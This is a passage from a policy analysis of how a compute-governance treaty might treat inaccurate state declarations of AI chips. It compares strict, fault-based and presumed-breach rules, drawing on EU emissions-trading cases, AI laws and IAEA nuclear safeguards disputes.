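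Under Article XI, which covers disputes, any party can raise a concern about another, even if the situation is ambiguous. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve it, the first party can ask for help from the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The article sets no standard of proof and does not oblige the Council to act. The draft requires consensus for "proactive" Council decisions, so if a finding of violation counts as proactive, either country could block a finding against itself.

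Article XII allows Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, only when there is credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence. The actions must also be necessary and proportionate. A violation of Article V can help make the case for them, but a clerical error is not aimed at superintelligence, so twelve thousand missing chips would not justify a strike on their own. If there were also credible evidence that someone was using the chips for a prohibited training run, the presumption in Article II could establish the aim.

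The MIRI draft has a strict accuracy duty but does not treat every unexplained discrepancy as a breach. A state that gives no convincing answer within five days faces a political decision by the Council. It would be unwise to read too much into the missing fault element, because a closely related text calls itself illustrative and says its drafters are not well versed in international law. That text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so one member could not block a finding alone.

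### Inspections that start automatically

A rule can also be automatic at an earlier stage, the decision whether to inspect. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed that anomalies in compute data should automatically trigger challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. Their proposal would use data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with data that operators volunteer.

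Their argument is that states have historically failed to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. With an automatic trigger, no government has to make the accusation. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block one. The related treaty text on the book's website requires only a majority in its *Article X*.

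A trigger for an inspection is not a finding of breach, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not propose to treat it as one, so its threshold can be lower. An unnecessary inspection takes staff time and may expose commercial secrets, but an honest state can recover from it more easily than from a public finding that it broke a treaty.

The threshold still can't be too low. Suppose the secretariat checks 100 data centres in one country every week. If each check has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, the checks will trigger about 118 unnecessary inspections a year. At 0.13%, they will trigger about seven. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, so the higher rate would use up the allowance in about two months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this calibration to later work.

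### Late allowances and wrong reports

The European Union's emissions trading system has a tested automatic penalty, although it applies to companies. An operator reports its greenhouse gas emissions for the year, and an independent verifier checks the report. Under the rules that applied in the cases below, the operator then had to surrender one allowance for each tonne by 30 April. If it surrendered too few, it paid a fixed penalty for each missing tonne (€40 in the first three years, then €100) and still owed the allowances.

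In *Billerud Karlsborg AB, Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered two Swedish companies that had missed the deadline for surrendering their allowances. Together they owed allowances for 53,261 tonnes, and the Swedish authorities fined them about €2.1 million. The companies said they had held enough allowances all along and blamed an internal administrative breakdown. The Court held that this did not excuse them, because the law required them to surrender the allowances so that the authorities could cancel them.

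The Court reasoned that emissions trading needs strict accounting because it works only if everyone can trust the records of who holds and surrenders allowances. A fixed penalty also discourages companies from manipulating the market. Companies could avoid the penalty only in cases of force majeure, meaning unusual and unforeseeable events beyond their control that made compliance impossible despite all due care. National courts could not reduce the amount. The Court considered this proportionate, partly because companies had four months to prepare. Governments could send reminders but did not have to. In a 2020 order, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) summarises, the Court allowed the penalty even though the authorities had warned the operator the previous year and did not warn it again.

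Two years after Billerud, the Court reached a different result in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015). Nordzucker, which ran a German sugar refinery, reported 40,288 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2005 but left out 2,673 tonnes from drying sugar beet pulp, about 6% of the true total. The company said it had relied on a letter from the environment ministry stating that drying facilities were outside the scheme. A verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered the matching allowances on time. The German authority later found the omission. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered the remaining allowances, but the authority still fined it €106,920.

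The Court held that the automatic penalty did not apply. The directive based the number of allowances due on the verified report, and Nordzucker had surrendered that number. The Court would not read the directive as requiring an automatic penalty for breach of a duty that the directive did not clearly specify. It also found that such a penalty would be disproportionate, because an operator acting in good faith could not foresee with enough certainty what later checks would find. Nordzucker could still face a penalty under national law, but the authorities would have to consider whether it had acted in good faith or fraudulently.

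Neither decision depended on a finding that the company had meant to cheat. Advocate General Wahl (2015), in his opinion advising the Court in Nordzucker, attributed the difference to what each company could know. Billerud could know exactly how many allowances it owed and when they were due, whereas Nordzucker could not know with enough certainty before the deadline that its verified figure was too low.

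By analogy, a compute agreement could apply a strict rule to things that a state can check before it files. These would include the filing date, the required fields and the presence of every site from the previous register, and could include the number of chips at a declared government site, where officials can read the serial numbers. An automatic penalty is harder to justify when the gap appears only in sales records that the state has never seen, or when reasonable officials disagree about whether a chip counts. A drafter who wants strict liability in those cases too should state it expressly, since the Court refused to infer it. The UK Government's *UK ETS Penalties Consultation* describes separate penalty provisions in Britain's emissions scheme for under-reporting that comes to light after a company has filed.

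A treaty could also copy the independent verifier. Auditors would check each declaration before filing, and their approval would protect the state from an automatic penalty for errors found later. The German government objected in Nordzucker that companies could mislead the verifier and escape the penalty. Wahl replied that national authorities could punish such fraud severely under other provisions. That answer works less well for a treaty, because no regulator has comparable power over a state. A state could also put pressure on its own auditors, so the protection would be safer if the auditors came from the technical secretariat.

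The amount of the penalty does not carry over easily either. The Court accepted €40 per tonne partly because it was double the expected price of an allowance, but undeclared chips have no such market price. The fixed amount is controversial even within emissions trading. A Finnish thesis, *Case Billerud and the Proportionality of the EU ETS Excess Emissions Penalty*, argues that fixed penalties suit cases where harm is hard to assess and fines are fairly low, and that Billerud met neither condition. Missing chips probably meet the first, because the harm they will do is hard to assess, but a fine large enough to deter a government would not meet the second.

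Emissions law also has milder automatic measures. The UK ETS Authority (2024) committed to a "deficit notice" that would require a company to surrender its missing allowances, with a penalty if it failed to comply. The German law in Nordzucker's case went further. If a company had not reported properly, the authority estimated its emissions, and the company owed allowances on that estimate unless it filed a proper report during the proceedings. A compute agreement could similarly treat the state in the example as owning 112,000 chips under every limit and inspection schedule until it showed otherwise. That would give the state a reason to look for the missing paperwork before anyone had to decide whether it was in breach.

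## Requiring proof of negligence, knowledge or intent

Under a fault-based duty, a state that makes an inaccurate declaration breaches the agreement only if someone proves it was at fault. If a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and turns out to have 112,000, it must still correct the declaration and account for the extra chips, whether or not fault is proven. Germany's emissions law similarly could charge a company for unreported tonnes without first deciding whether anyone was at fault. How much a fault requirement protects states depends on the kind of fault the agreement specifies, because an inspector can prove carelessness much more easily than a plan to deceive.

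### Why a drafter might require fault

Requiring a physical count before finding a breach of a strict duty already protects a state from errors in the secretariat's noisy estimate. A fault-based duty would also protect a ministry that made all the usual checks but missed a cloud company's chips because the invoices were forged, which a strict duty would not.

Requiring proof of fault also makes a finding of breach stronger evidence that a state is hiding chips. In the earlier example of twenty states and a margin of 20,000 chips, about 42% of the flags in an average year fall on the one state that is hiding some. Suppose the secretariat can prove intent in one in five of the flagged cases where it exists, and wrongly finds it in one in a hundred false alarms. About 93% of its findings would then be against the state that is hiding chips. Governments could respond severely to findings that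 reliable. If every flag counted as a breach, most findings would be wrong and would hardly justify a strong protest.

Fault-based national law also creates a problem if the agreement imposes a strict duty. A government could be in breach because of a company's wrong figures even though its own law excuses the company for an honest mistake.

### What European and American AI laws require

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The listed offences include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. A careful provider that makes an honest mistake should escape a fine, but the Commission does not have to prove intent to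 mislead.

The Commission applies the same standard in merger control, which is a better guide to how it works because this power was due to start only in August 2026. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying, during the review of its WhatsApp purchase, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts. Facebook's staff knew at the time that matching was possible.

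California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Legislators narrowed the ban before passing the bill. The California State Assembly's analysis records an exemption for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", and a parallel California Legislature analysis records a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

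A developer has to meet both of the exemption's conditions, so one that sincerely believed something no careful developer would have believed gets no protection. In substance this is close to a negligence standard, although a company that relies on an exemption will probably have to show the basis for its belief.

New York at first gave speakers more protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that an early draft of the California bill resembled New York's RAISE Act in prohibiting false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited such statements only if a developer made them *knowingly*. The state has since amended the act, so the 2025 wording is evidence of what legislators would accept, not of the current law.

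The European and Californian rules therefore support a fault-based duty in which carelessness is enough, but give little support to one that requires intent to deceive. They support even a negligence standard only by analogy, because they deal partly with judgements about risk, on which honest experts disagree, while a chip count has a right answer. Regulators can also demand a company's internal documents, which is how they usually learn what its staff knew, but few governments would let a technical secretariat read a ministry's correspondence.

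### When a company misleads its own government

Suppose the cloud company in the example deliberately left its 12,000 chips off the return. The company knew that the state's declaration was false, but the ministry that signed it did not. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which most lawyers treat as the starting point, hold a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs, but for that of private businesses only in limited circumstances, such as when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under those rules, the company's knowledge would not count as the state's unless officials had arranged the omission.

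If the agreement adds nothing to this, a government benefits from not asking questions. The drafter can reduce that benefit in several ways, which work against different kinds of cheating.

The agreement could count knowledge held anywhere in the government as the state's knowledge. This would cover a case where the army runs a secret cluster and hides it from the ministry that makes the declarations. The rule would be harsh on a large government whose agencies fail to share information, but a state is better placed than any outsider to fix that.

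The agreement could also treat what state-owned companies know as known to the government, but it would be hard to decide which companies count. Governments own minority stakes in some AI companies, appoint directors to others and are the largest customer of many more, so the parties would end up arguing about corporate control instead of chips. Extending the rule to every company would end that argument, but the duty would then be strict whenever a company lied, even if the agreement's text required fault.

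For genuinely private companies, it is better to judge the government by what it did to check them. The agreement could require each state to punish false returns, inspect a sample of sites and compare the companies' figures with their purchases. A state that did all this would not be at fault for a well-hidden lie, but a state that did none of it would have failed in its own duty, and nobody would need to decide whether the company's knowledge counted as the state's. The agreement should also treat officials as knowing anything they deliberately avoided finding out.

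### The price of having to prove intent

Under the strict rule, a state hiding 15,000 chips faced an expected penalty of 31 per report. If the secretariat can prove intent in only one flagged case in five, the expected penalty falls to 6.2. A state that gains 20 per reporting period from the hidden chips would then keep hiding them.

To deter that state, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to more than 320. If the chips were worth 40 to it, the penalty would have to be about 650. Hiding more chips makes a flag more likely, but fault must still be proved. A state that hides 40,000 chips will almost certainly exceed the margin, yet with a penalty of 100 its expected penalty is only about 20 if the chance of proof stays at one in five.

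Proof would also come slowly. The state that hides 15,000 chips exceeds the margin a little more than once a year. On average, it could expect about four years between findings, which is long enough to train several generations of models.

The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and the true rate could be much lower or higher. A concealment that involves hundreds of engineers probably leaves more messages and potential whistleblowers than one that involves a single warehouse manager. The rate also depends on the standard of proof. A body that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will establish intent less often than one that acts on strong suspicion, but it will also make fewer wrongful convictions. The drafter has to choose both the standard of proof and the level of fault required, and nuclear safeguards show what can happen when a treaty specifies neither.

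### Three states with undeclared nuclear material

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare their nuclear material under a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's 35-state Board of Governors decides whether a state is in "non-compliance". The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but does not define the term or specify whether a state has to be at fault.

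Between 2003 and 2006 the Board dealt with three states that had failed to declare material and experiments. The details below come mainly from Goldschmidt's *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) and Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015). Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department during the South Korean and Egyptian cases, so he is well informed about them but not neutral.

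| | Iran | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it failed to report | Centrifuge tests with 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride; experiments using about 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 400 kg of uranium dioxide and 30 kg of uranium metal | Laser enrichment in 2000 that produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium; uranium conversion and plutonium experiments in the 1980s | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods enriched to 10%; irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003 |
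| Signs of intent | The IAEA's director general reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work | Officials had refused some visits, but inspectors found no sign of a weapons plan | Inspectors found no policy of concealment and no military involvement |
| What the Board did | Found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006 | Expressed serious concern in November 2004 but made no finding | Endorsed the director general's report in 2005 but made no finding |

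The Board had a damning report on Iran in November 2003 but did not find it in non-compliance. Iran had just agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections, and those governments had indicated that the Board could then settle the matter. Two such deals collapsed, and Iran resumed uranium conversion in 2005. That September, the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's many failures and breaches, most of which it had known about for two years, amounted to non-compliance.

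South Korea reported its laser experiments itself in August 2004, while preparing a declaration under a new inspection agreement. It said that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had acted without the government's knowledge or permission. The Board welcomed its cooperation and noted that the quantities were not significant. Findlay describes intense South Korean lobbying in Washington, where some officials did not want the Board to treat a key ally as it treated Iran. South Korea's explanation was also open to doubt, because in 1999 it had refused to acknowledge its plutonium experiments, and in 2002 and 2003 it had turned down requests to visit the institute's laser centre.

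IAEA staff noticed that scientific publications mentioned work missing from Egypt's declaration. Egypt blamed a lack of clarity about its obligations. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Egyptian director general, later attributed the failures to poor oversight, "sloppiness and neglect". He said that Egyptian officials had tried to delay the first inspection only because they were embarrassed and wanted to clean the place up. Olli Heinonen, a senior safeguards official at the agency, spoke of "cheating, lying, threatening" when Findlay interviewed him about Egypt's later dispute with the agency. If two insiders can judge the same government so differently, a rule that depends on whether a government was honest will be hard to apply.

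Intent seems to have mattered a good deal to the Board. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, compared the Board's decisions. The cases that the Board reported to the Security Council shared several features, including evidence of concealment, evidence that the omission was deliberate, and at least grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons. The Board did not require proof of any of these. In South Korea's case, it accepted the government's assurance that it had not known, and gave weight to the lack of evidence that the government had wanted such a capacity.

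So the Board applied an unwritten fault standard with a low standard of proof. It also settled the attribution question in South Korea's favour by considering what ministers in Seoul had known rather than what scientists at a state research institute had. But three cases cannot show how much intent counted on its own, because South Korea and Egypt also had smaller quantities, better relations with the inspectors and, in South Korea's case, a powerful ally.

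### Should intent have counted?

Goldschmidt thinks the Board was wrong not to find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. He argues that a failure to declare nuclear material "cannot be considered a small, technical reporting mistake", and that one lasting for years is non-compliance whatever the reason. He rejects the excuse that Egyptian scientists had published some of their work, because any state with a secret programme could then publish a paper and later claim an oversight. He also points out that the quantities in Iran's undeclared experiments could be called small too. He accepts that the cases differed in seriousness, with no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt. But he objects that the Board let this difference decide whether there was non-compliance at all, which made its decisions look selective and let Iran argue that it had been singled out.

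His remedy is close to a strict duty with flexible consequences. The Board would treat any special report about a state as a report of non-compliance, unless the report said otherwise. It could still praise a cooperative state and inform the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it did in 2004 with Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme. The United States then began lifting its existing sanctions on Libya rather than imposing new ones. Findlay objects that the director general could add the words "said otherwise" whenever he wanted to avoid a finding, and that the Board has benefited from its flexibility. South Korea's lobbying also suggests that governments regard the label itself as a punishment, so a finding can harm a state even if no other penalty follows.

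James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, objects to judging intent at all. *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (Acton, 2009) argues that the IAEA's inspectors do not and cannot assess a state's intentions, and that when governments make intent the test, they get into unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities and decisive action becomes less likely. He found an early version of the argument in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The report describes it as a great advantage that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", in a passage he quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009).

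That advantage only partly carries over to compute. The 1946 plan would have banned national uranium mines and reactors outright, and no government builds a reactor by accident, but a ministry can easily miscount chips. The argument works best for conduct that has no innocent explanation, such as disconnecting a power meter or filing off serial numbers. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, similarly suggests that states should assume that the most serious cases of deliberate non-compliance also violate the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2009) summary, he wanted states to agree a list of such violations in advance, and considered it "virtually impossible" to build a weapon without committing at least one. Governments would then not have to argue about whether the state wanted a weapon, though they would still face the narrower question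 of whether it acted deliberately.

The Iranian case is weaker evidence of delay than it first appears. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, report that the finding took more than two years and note the lack of an agreed definition of non-compliance. But Jenkins describes the November 2003 postponement as a conscious political decision to give diplomacy room, and says almost all Board members were content with it. Some also feared that a finding would automatically send the case to the Security Council. A strict definition of non-compliance would have increased that fear.

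Daniel Joyner, a law professor, defends the lenient view of reporting failures in *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (Arms Control Law, 2013). He argues that an IAEA finding of noncompliance is a preliminary technical determination, which can rest on accounting lapses. A material breach of a treaty is much more serious, since it means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, and the IAEA has no judicial authority to declare one. Under its Statute, the agency should first ask for corrections. Joyner also reads the NPT as requiring states only to conclude a safeguards agreement, so breaking the agreement does not by itself break the NPT.

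In a debate reproduced in *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford, 2012), Joyner says that minor accounting omissions have happened frequently and in many countries, and his opponents do not dispute this. Findlay cites a standard account of safeguards, according to which inspectors normally settle short delays and unintentional errors without involving the Board. Australia, which had pressed for a clear finding on Iran, told the Board in 2004 that not every safeguards breach amounts to non-compliance.

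This supports a threshold of seriousness better than a requirement of fault, because someone may deliberately omit a gram of uranium or innocently lose a tonne. Joyner also argued in 2012 that Iran's safeguards agreement let the IAEA check only whether Iran's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. That reading would badly weaken a declaration system. Christopher Ford replied that Iran would then never have been in non-compliance, even while it was secretly working on enrichment, because it had not declared the work. Andreas Persbo, the third participant in the exchange, cited a resolution by the IAEA's members that calls for verification of both correctness and completeness. Ford and Persbo have the stronger argument, but a compute agreement can avoid the dispute by giving the secretariat express authority to look for undeclared chips.

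### The finding against Iran in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, on the ground that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The decision followed an IAEA report of 31 May. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the agency connected four sites and some missing uranium, and concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared "structured nuclear programme". Iran had kept material or equipment from the programme at the fourth site until 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone. The agency also complained that Iran's inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations had seriously obstructed its work.

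The Board's finding did not require proof of why Iran had left the material out. Inspectors could document late answers, contradictory answers and missing material, even though motives were hard to establish because most of the programme dated from before 2004. The wider accusation of a weapons programme no doubt influenced the vote, but the finding did not depend on it.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned in September after the three European governments invoked a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. The attacks would have needed long preparation, so the sequence does not show that the finding caused them. Verma (2026), in *Emerging Nuclear Dynamics in West Asia and Northeast Asia*, argues that the military action strengthened other states' belief that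 only a nuclear capability guarantees a regime's survival. Drafters cannot control what governments do with a finding, which is a reason to define in the text exactly what the finding means, so that nobody can present a failure to answer letters as proof of a secret programme.

### Judging negligence from the records

Negligence is easier to prove than intent because an inspector can compare what officials did with what they should have done. The IAEA already looks for evidence of this kind. Its safeguards glossary, which Findlay quotes, lists "anomalies" worth attention because they might result from diversion or might prevent inspectors from ruling it out. Two examples are a significant departure from the agreed system of records and reports, and an operator's failure to follow agreed measurement standards. Inspectors can observe both at the site. The glossary has no legal force, and an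 anomaly is not a finding of negligence, but the list shows that a verifier can describe bad record-keeping without discussing anyone's motives.

A compute agreement could list the checks each ministry is expected to make, such as collecting serial numbers from every large operator and comparing returns with purchase invoices. The secretariat would then ask for the working papers. If the ministry never made the comparison, it would have no papers to show, and the secretariat could find negligence without evidence from a defector or an intercepted message.

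The effect on deterrence could be large. Suppose the secretariat can prove negligence in three out of five flagged cases of real concealment, and one false alarm in ten exposes poor records. With a penalty of 100, the state hiding 15,000 chips would face an expected penalty of 18.6 per report, three times as much as under the intent standard. An honest state would face 0.23 on average, and the penalties would fall on states with poor records. These rates are guesses, but the gap between them and the rate for intent is plausible, because the evidence of negligence is usually a document that ought to exist.

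A negligence standard also makes ignorance a less useful excuse. South Korea's government could answer an accusation of intent by saying that it had not known about its scientists' experiments. Under a negligence rule, it would still have to explain how a state institute had worked with undeclared uranium, on and off, for two decades. According to ElBaradei, the government later dismissed staff and created a new oversight body, which more or less conceded that its oversight had been inadequate. But the rule only deters cheating if the penalty for negligence is more than trivial, because otherwise a state caught hiding chips will readily admit to negligence.

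A well-organised cheat can still escape. An army could buy smuggled chips through front companies and keep them out of every civilian record, even if the ministry did all its checks correctly. The secretariat would then find nothing wrong with the paperwork and would have to prove what the army knew.

The required checks could also be unfair to states with small administrations. A checklist suitable for the United States would overwhelm a ministry with four officials and two data centres, so the checks should depend on how many chips a state has. What counts as reasonable should also change with experience. Egypt said that it had misunderstood its obligations, and Goldschmidt found this a weak excuse because the IAEA had by then reported extensively on Iran and Libya. The same excuse would be much stronger for a ministry filing its first compute declaration under untested definitions, but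 would weaken with each later filing.

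## Letting the state explain, and scaling the penalty to fault

A drafter who finds a strict duty too harsh and fault too hard to prove can choose an intermediate rule. One option is to presume a breach when there is a discrepancy and leave the state to account for it, so that the secretariat doesn't have to guess at motives. Another is a graded rule, under which every wrong declaration is a breach but the penalty depends on how the error came about. A treaty could use both, because the presumption is about whether a breach occurred, while the grading affects only the penalty.

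### From a query to a finding

It is fair to hold a state's silence against it only if the state knew what it had to explain, had time to explain it and could tell what would count as an answer. A presumed-breach clause therefore needs more procedure than a strict one.

The process starts with a notice to the state. Paragraph 30 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements under the NPT, requires the IAEA to state how much material it could not account for, over what period, and how accurate that figure is. A compute notice could give similar details: "sales records indicate 112,000 H100-equivalents on 30 June, give or take 4,000, against 100,000 declared". It should also list the shipments behind the estimate, since otherwise the ministry will not know which of several hundred companies to ask. Listing them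 is difficult if the evidence came from a foreign intelligence agency that wants to protect its source. The secretariat could still use such evidence to choose where to inspect, but it should base a finding only on evidence that the state has had a chance to answer.

The deadline is harder to set. Scher and colleagues shortened the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. A ministry can find an export licence in five days, but it probably cannot trace 12,000 chips through a chain of brokers. The treaty could instead allow five days for a first reply and an order to preserve records, 30 days for the documents, and another 30 for a physical count if the documents don't settle the matter. Other governments would accept that timetable only if they had some protection in the meantime, such as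 a rule that the disputed chips count against the state's limits.

The treaty should also list the records a state must keep, such as serial numbers, purchase invoices, export papers and certificates of destruction, because nobody can reconstruct a missing invoice years later. Chips bought before the treaty need an easier rule. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the roughly 4.5 million chips Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million and a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners held the rest. An honest government may have no paperwork for these older chips, so the secretariat should accept a physical count instead.

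An explanation should succeed if it is more likely than not to be true. If the state had to remove all doubt, the presumption would work much like a strict rule without a defence. If any plausible story were enough, a forged invoice would defeat the presumption. A partial explanation should count for the chips it covers. For example, if the state has good export papers for 9,000 of the 12,000 chips, the remaining 3,000 are within its 5% margin and the case can close.

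Someone then has to decide whether there was a breach, and Findlay warns that the IAEA's process for doing so "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", because careful definitions are hardest to apply in the ambiguous cases where governments most want guidance. He prefers that the secretariat report the facts and the Board decide whether they amount to "non-compliance". A presumption can work with this arrangement if the treaty specifies what happens when the political body cannot agree. The World Trade Organization adopts its panels' reports unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Under a similar rule, an unexplained discrepancy would become a breach unless the council agreed otherwise, so a powerful state could not block a finding against itself. Findlay would probably object that this gives up flexibility that the IAEA's Board has found useful.

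### "Not able to verify"

Nuclear safeguards already contain something close to a presumption. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA template applies when the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board may then report the state to the UN Security Council and take other measures, such as suspending technical assistance, without having to find that the state diverted anything. But it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

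In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) explains why the negotiators wrote it this way. Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants wrote in 1984. According to that history, the negotiators doubted that inspectors would ever prove diversion, since nobody expected them to find a finished bomb. They therefore wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion, but they also wanted to protect states from findings over trivial matters. The opportunity to reassure the Board serves both aims, because a state with a good answer can clear itself, while ignoring the opportunity gives the Board a further reason to act.

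Carlson thinks that an undeclared stock of material creates a presumption against the state, which has to satisfy the agency that the failure to declare it had nothing to do with diversion. But he does not think the Board can conclude that the material was for weapons just because it doesn't know what the material was for. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it seriously before drawing a negative conclusion. The evidence must then make diversion more likely than not, which he describes as the usual standard in international fact-finding.

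This standard is in some tension with the text. Read literally, paragraph 19 would let the Board act even when the agency considers diversion unlikely but cannot rule it out. Carlson's reading is safer to copy. If inability to verify were enough on its own, a state could be in breach because there were too few inspectors.

A compute treaty could avoid the problem by attaching a different consequence to each conclusion. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how a state is using its hardware, the state must switch the hardware off, without anyone having to accuse it of anything. Inspectors then check that the hardware stays off. The secretariat could take precautions of this kind when it concludes "we cannot tell", and keep penalties for cases where concealment or carelessness is more likely than not.

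Under the nuclear rules, a state also has only one real chance to explain. Paragraph 22 of the template sends most disputes to arbitration but excludes findings under paragraph 19. That exclusion makes sense when waiting months for a tribunal could give a state time to build a weapon. A compute treaty could allow a later appeal without delaying the response, provided that the precautions stayed in force until the tribunal decided.

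### North Korea's plutonium and South Africa's uranium

In the early 1990s the IAEA had to check the first inventories of two states that had already run secret nuclear programmes, and both inventories seemed to contain discrepancies.

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated some plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation two years earlier. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) gives the amount as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. The government at first seemed open to inspections. Its foreign minister told a visiting American delegation that inspectors could see anything they wanted, including facilities missing from the inventory (Los Angeles Times 1992).

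By July the inspectors' samples had contradicted the declaration. The composition of the nuclear waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, while the declared plutonium implied waste that nobody had shown the inspectors. In a statement to the Security Council, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match (IAEA, 1993). The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright, who also drew on intelligence estimates, thought that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms.

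According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency tried to resolve this by taking more samples, requesting operating records and asking to visit two sites it suspected of holding waste. In September 1992 officials briefly saw a military building that appeared to have one storey, but satellite pictures later showed a lower floor hidden by landscaping. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from another country. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection and attached a list of the inconsistencies. On 25 February the Board called the access "essential and urgent" and asked for a report within a month. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, about nine months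 after the mismatch appeared.

The Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by refusing information and access, and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not find that North Korea had made a particular amount of plutonium or used any in a weapon, so it never had to settle whether the amount was grams or kilograms. Its evidence for the refusal was North Korea's own letters. North Korea called the inconsistencies a fabrication, but samples from the two sites would have been the obvious way to prove it.

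South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory that October. It had produced highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant since the late 1970s. Inspectors compared the natural uranium fed into the plant with the enriched and depleted uranium that came out, and some uranium-235 seemed to be missing. South Africa let them go through years of operating and accounting records and talk to the people who had run the plant. The inspectors used this information to recalculate the plant's output, and in 1993 the agency concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the normal uncertainty for a plant of that kind.

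South Africa did not cooperate fully at first. It revealed only in March 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty, and it had destroyed many of the design documents. Its inventory could therefore list the correct quantity of uranium while the government was still hiding what the uranium had been for. A state could similarly declare the right number of chips and conceal a prohibited training run.

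South Africa gave the inspectors an explanation that fitted the records and let them test it, although they did not get a perfect balance. This suggests that a presumption should depend heavily on whether the state lets inspectors examine its records, and less on whether the final numbers match exactly. Two cases cannot show how well such a rule would work in general, though, because South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Governments with less to hide find it easier to cooperate. A failure to explain is therefore evidence against a state, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent states also fail to explain.

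### How much an explanation changes

The earlier calculations for the strict rule assumed that no state could explain a gap. Suppose instead that honest states can explain 90% of their false alarms, and that a state hiding 15,000 chips can get 30% of its flags excused, perhaps with forged export papers. Every other flag still carries a penalty of 100. The honest state's expected penalty per report falls from 2.3 to 0.23, and the dishonest state's falls from 31 to 21.7.

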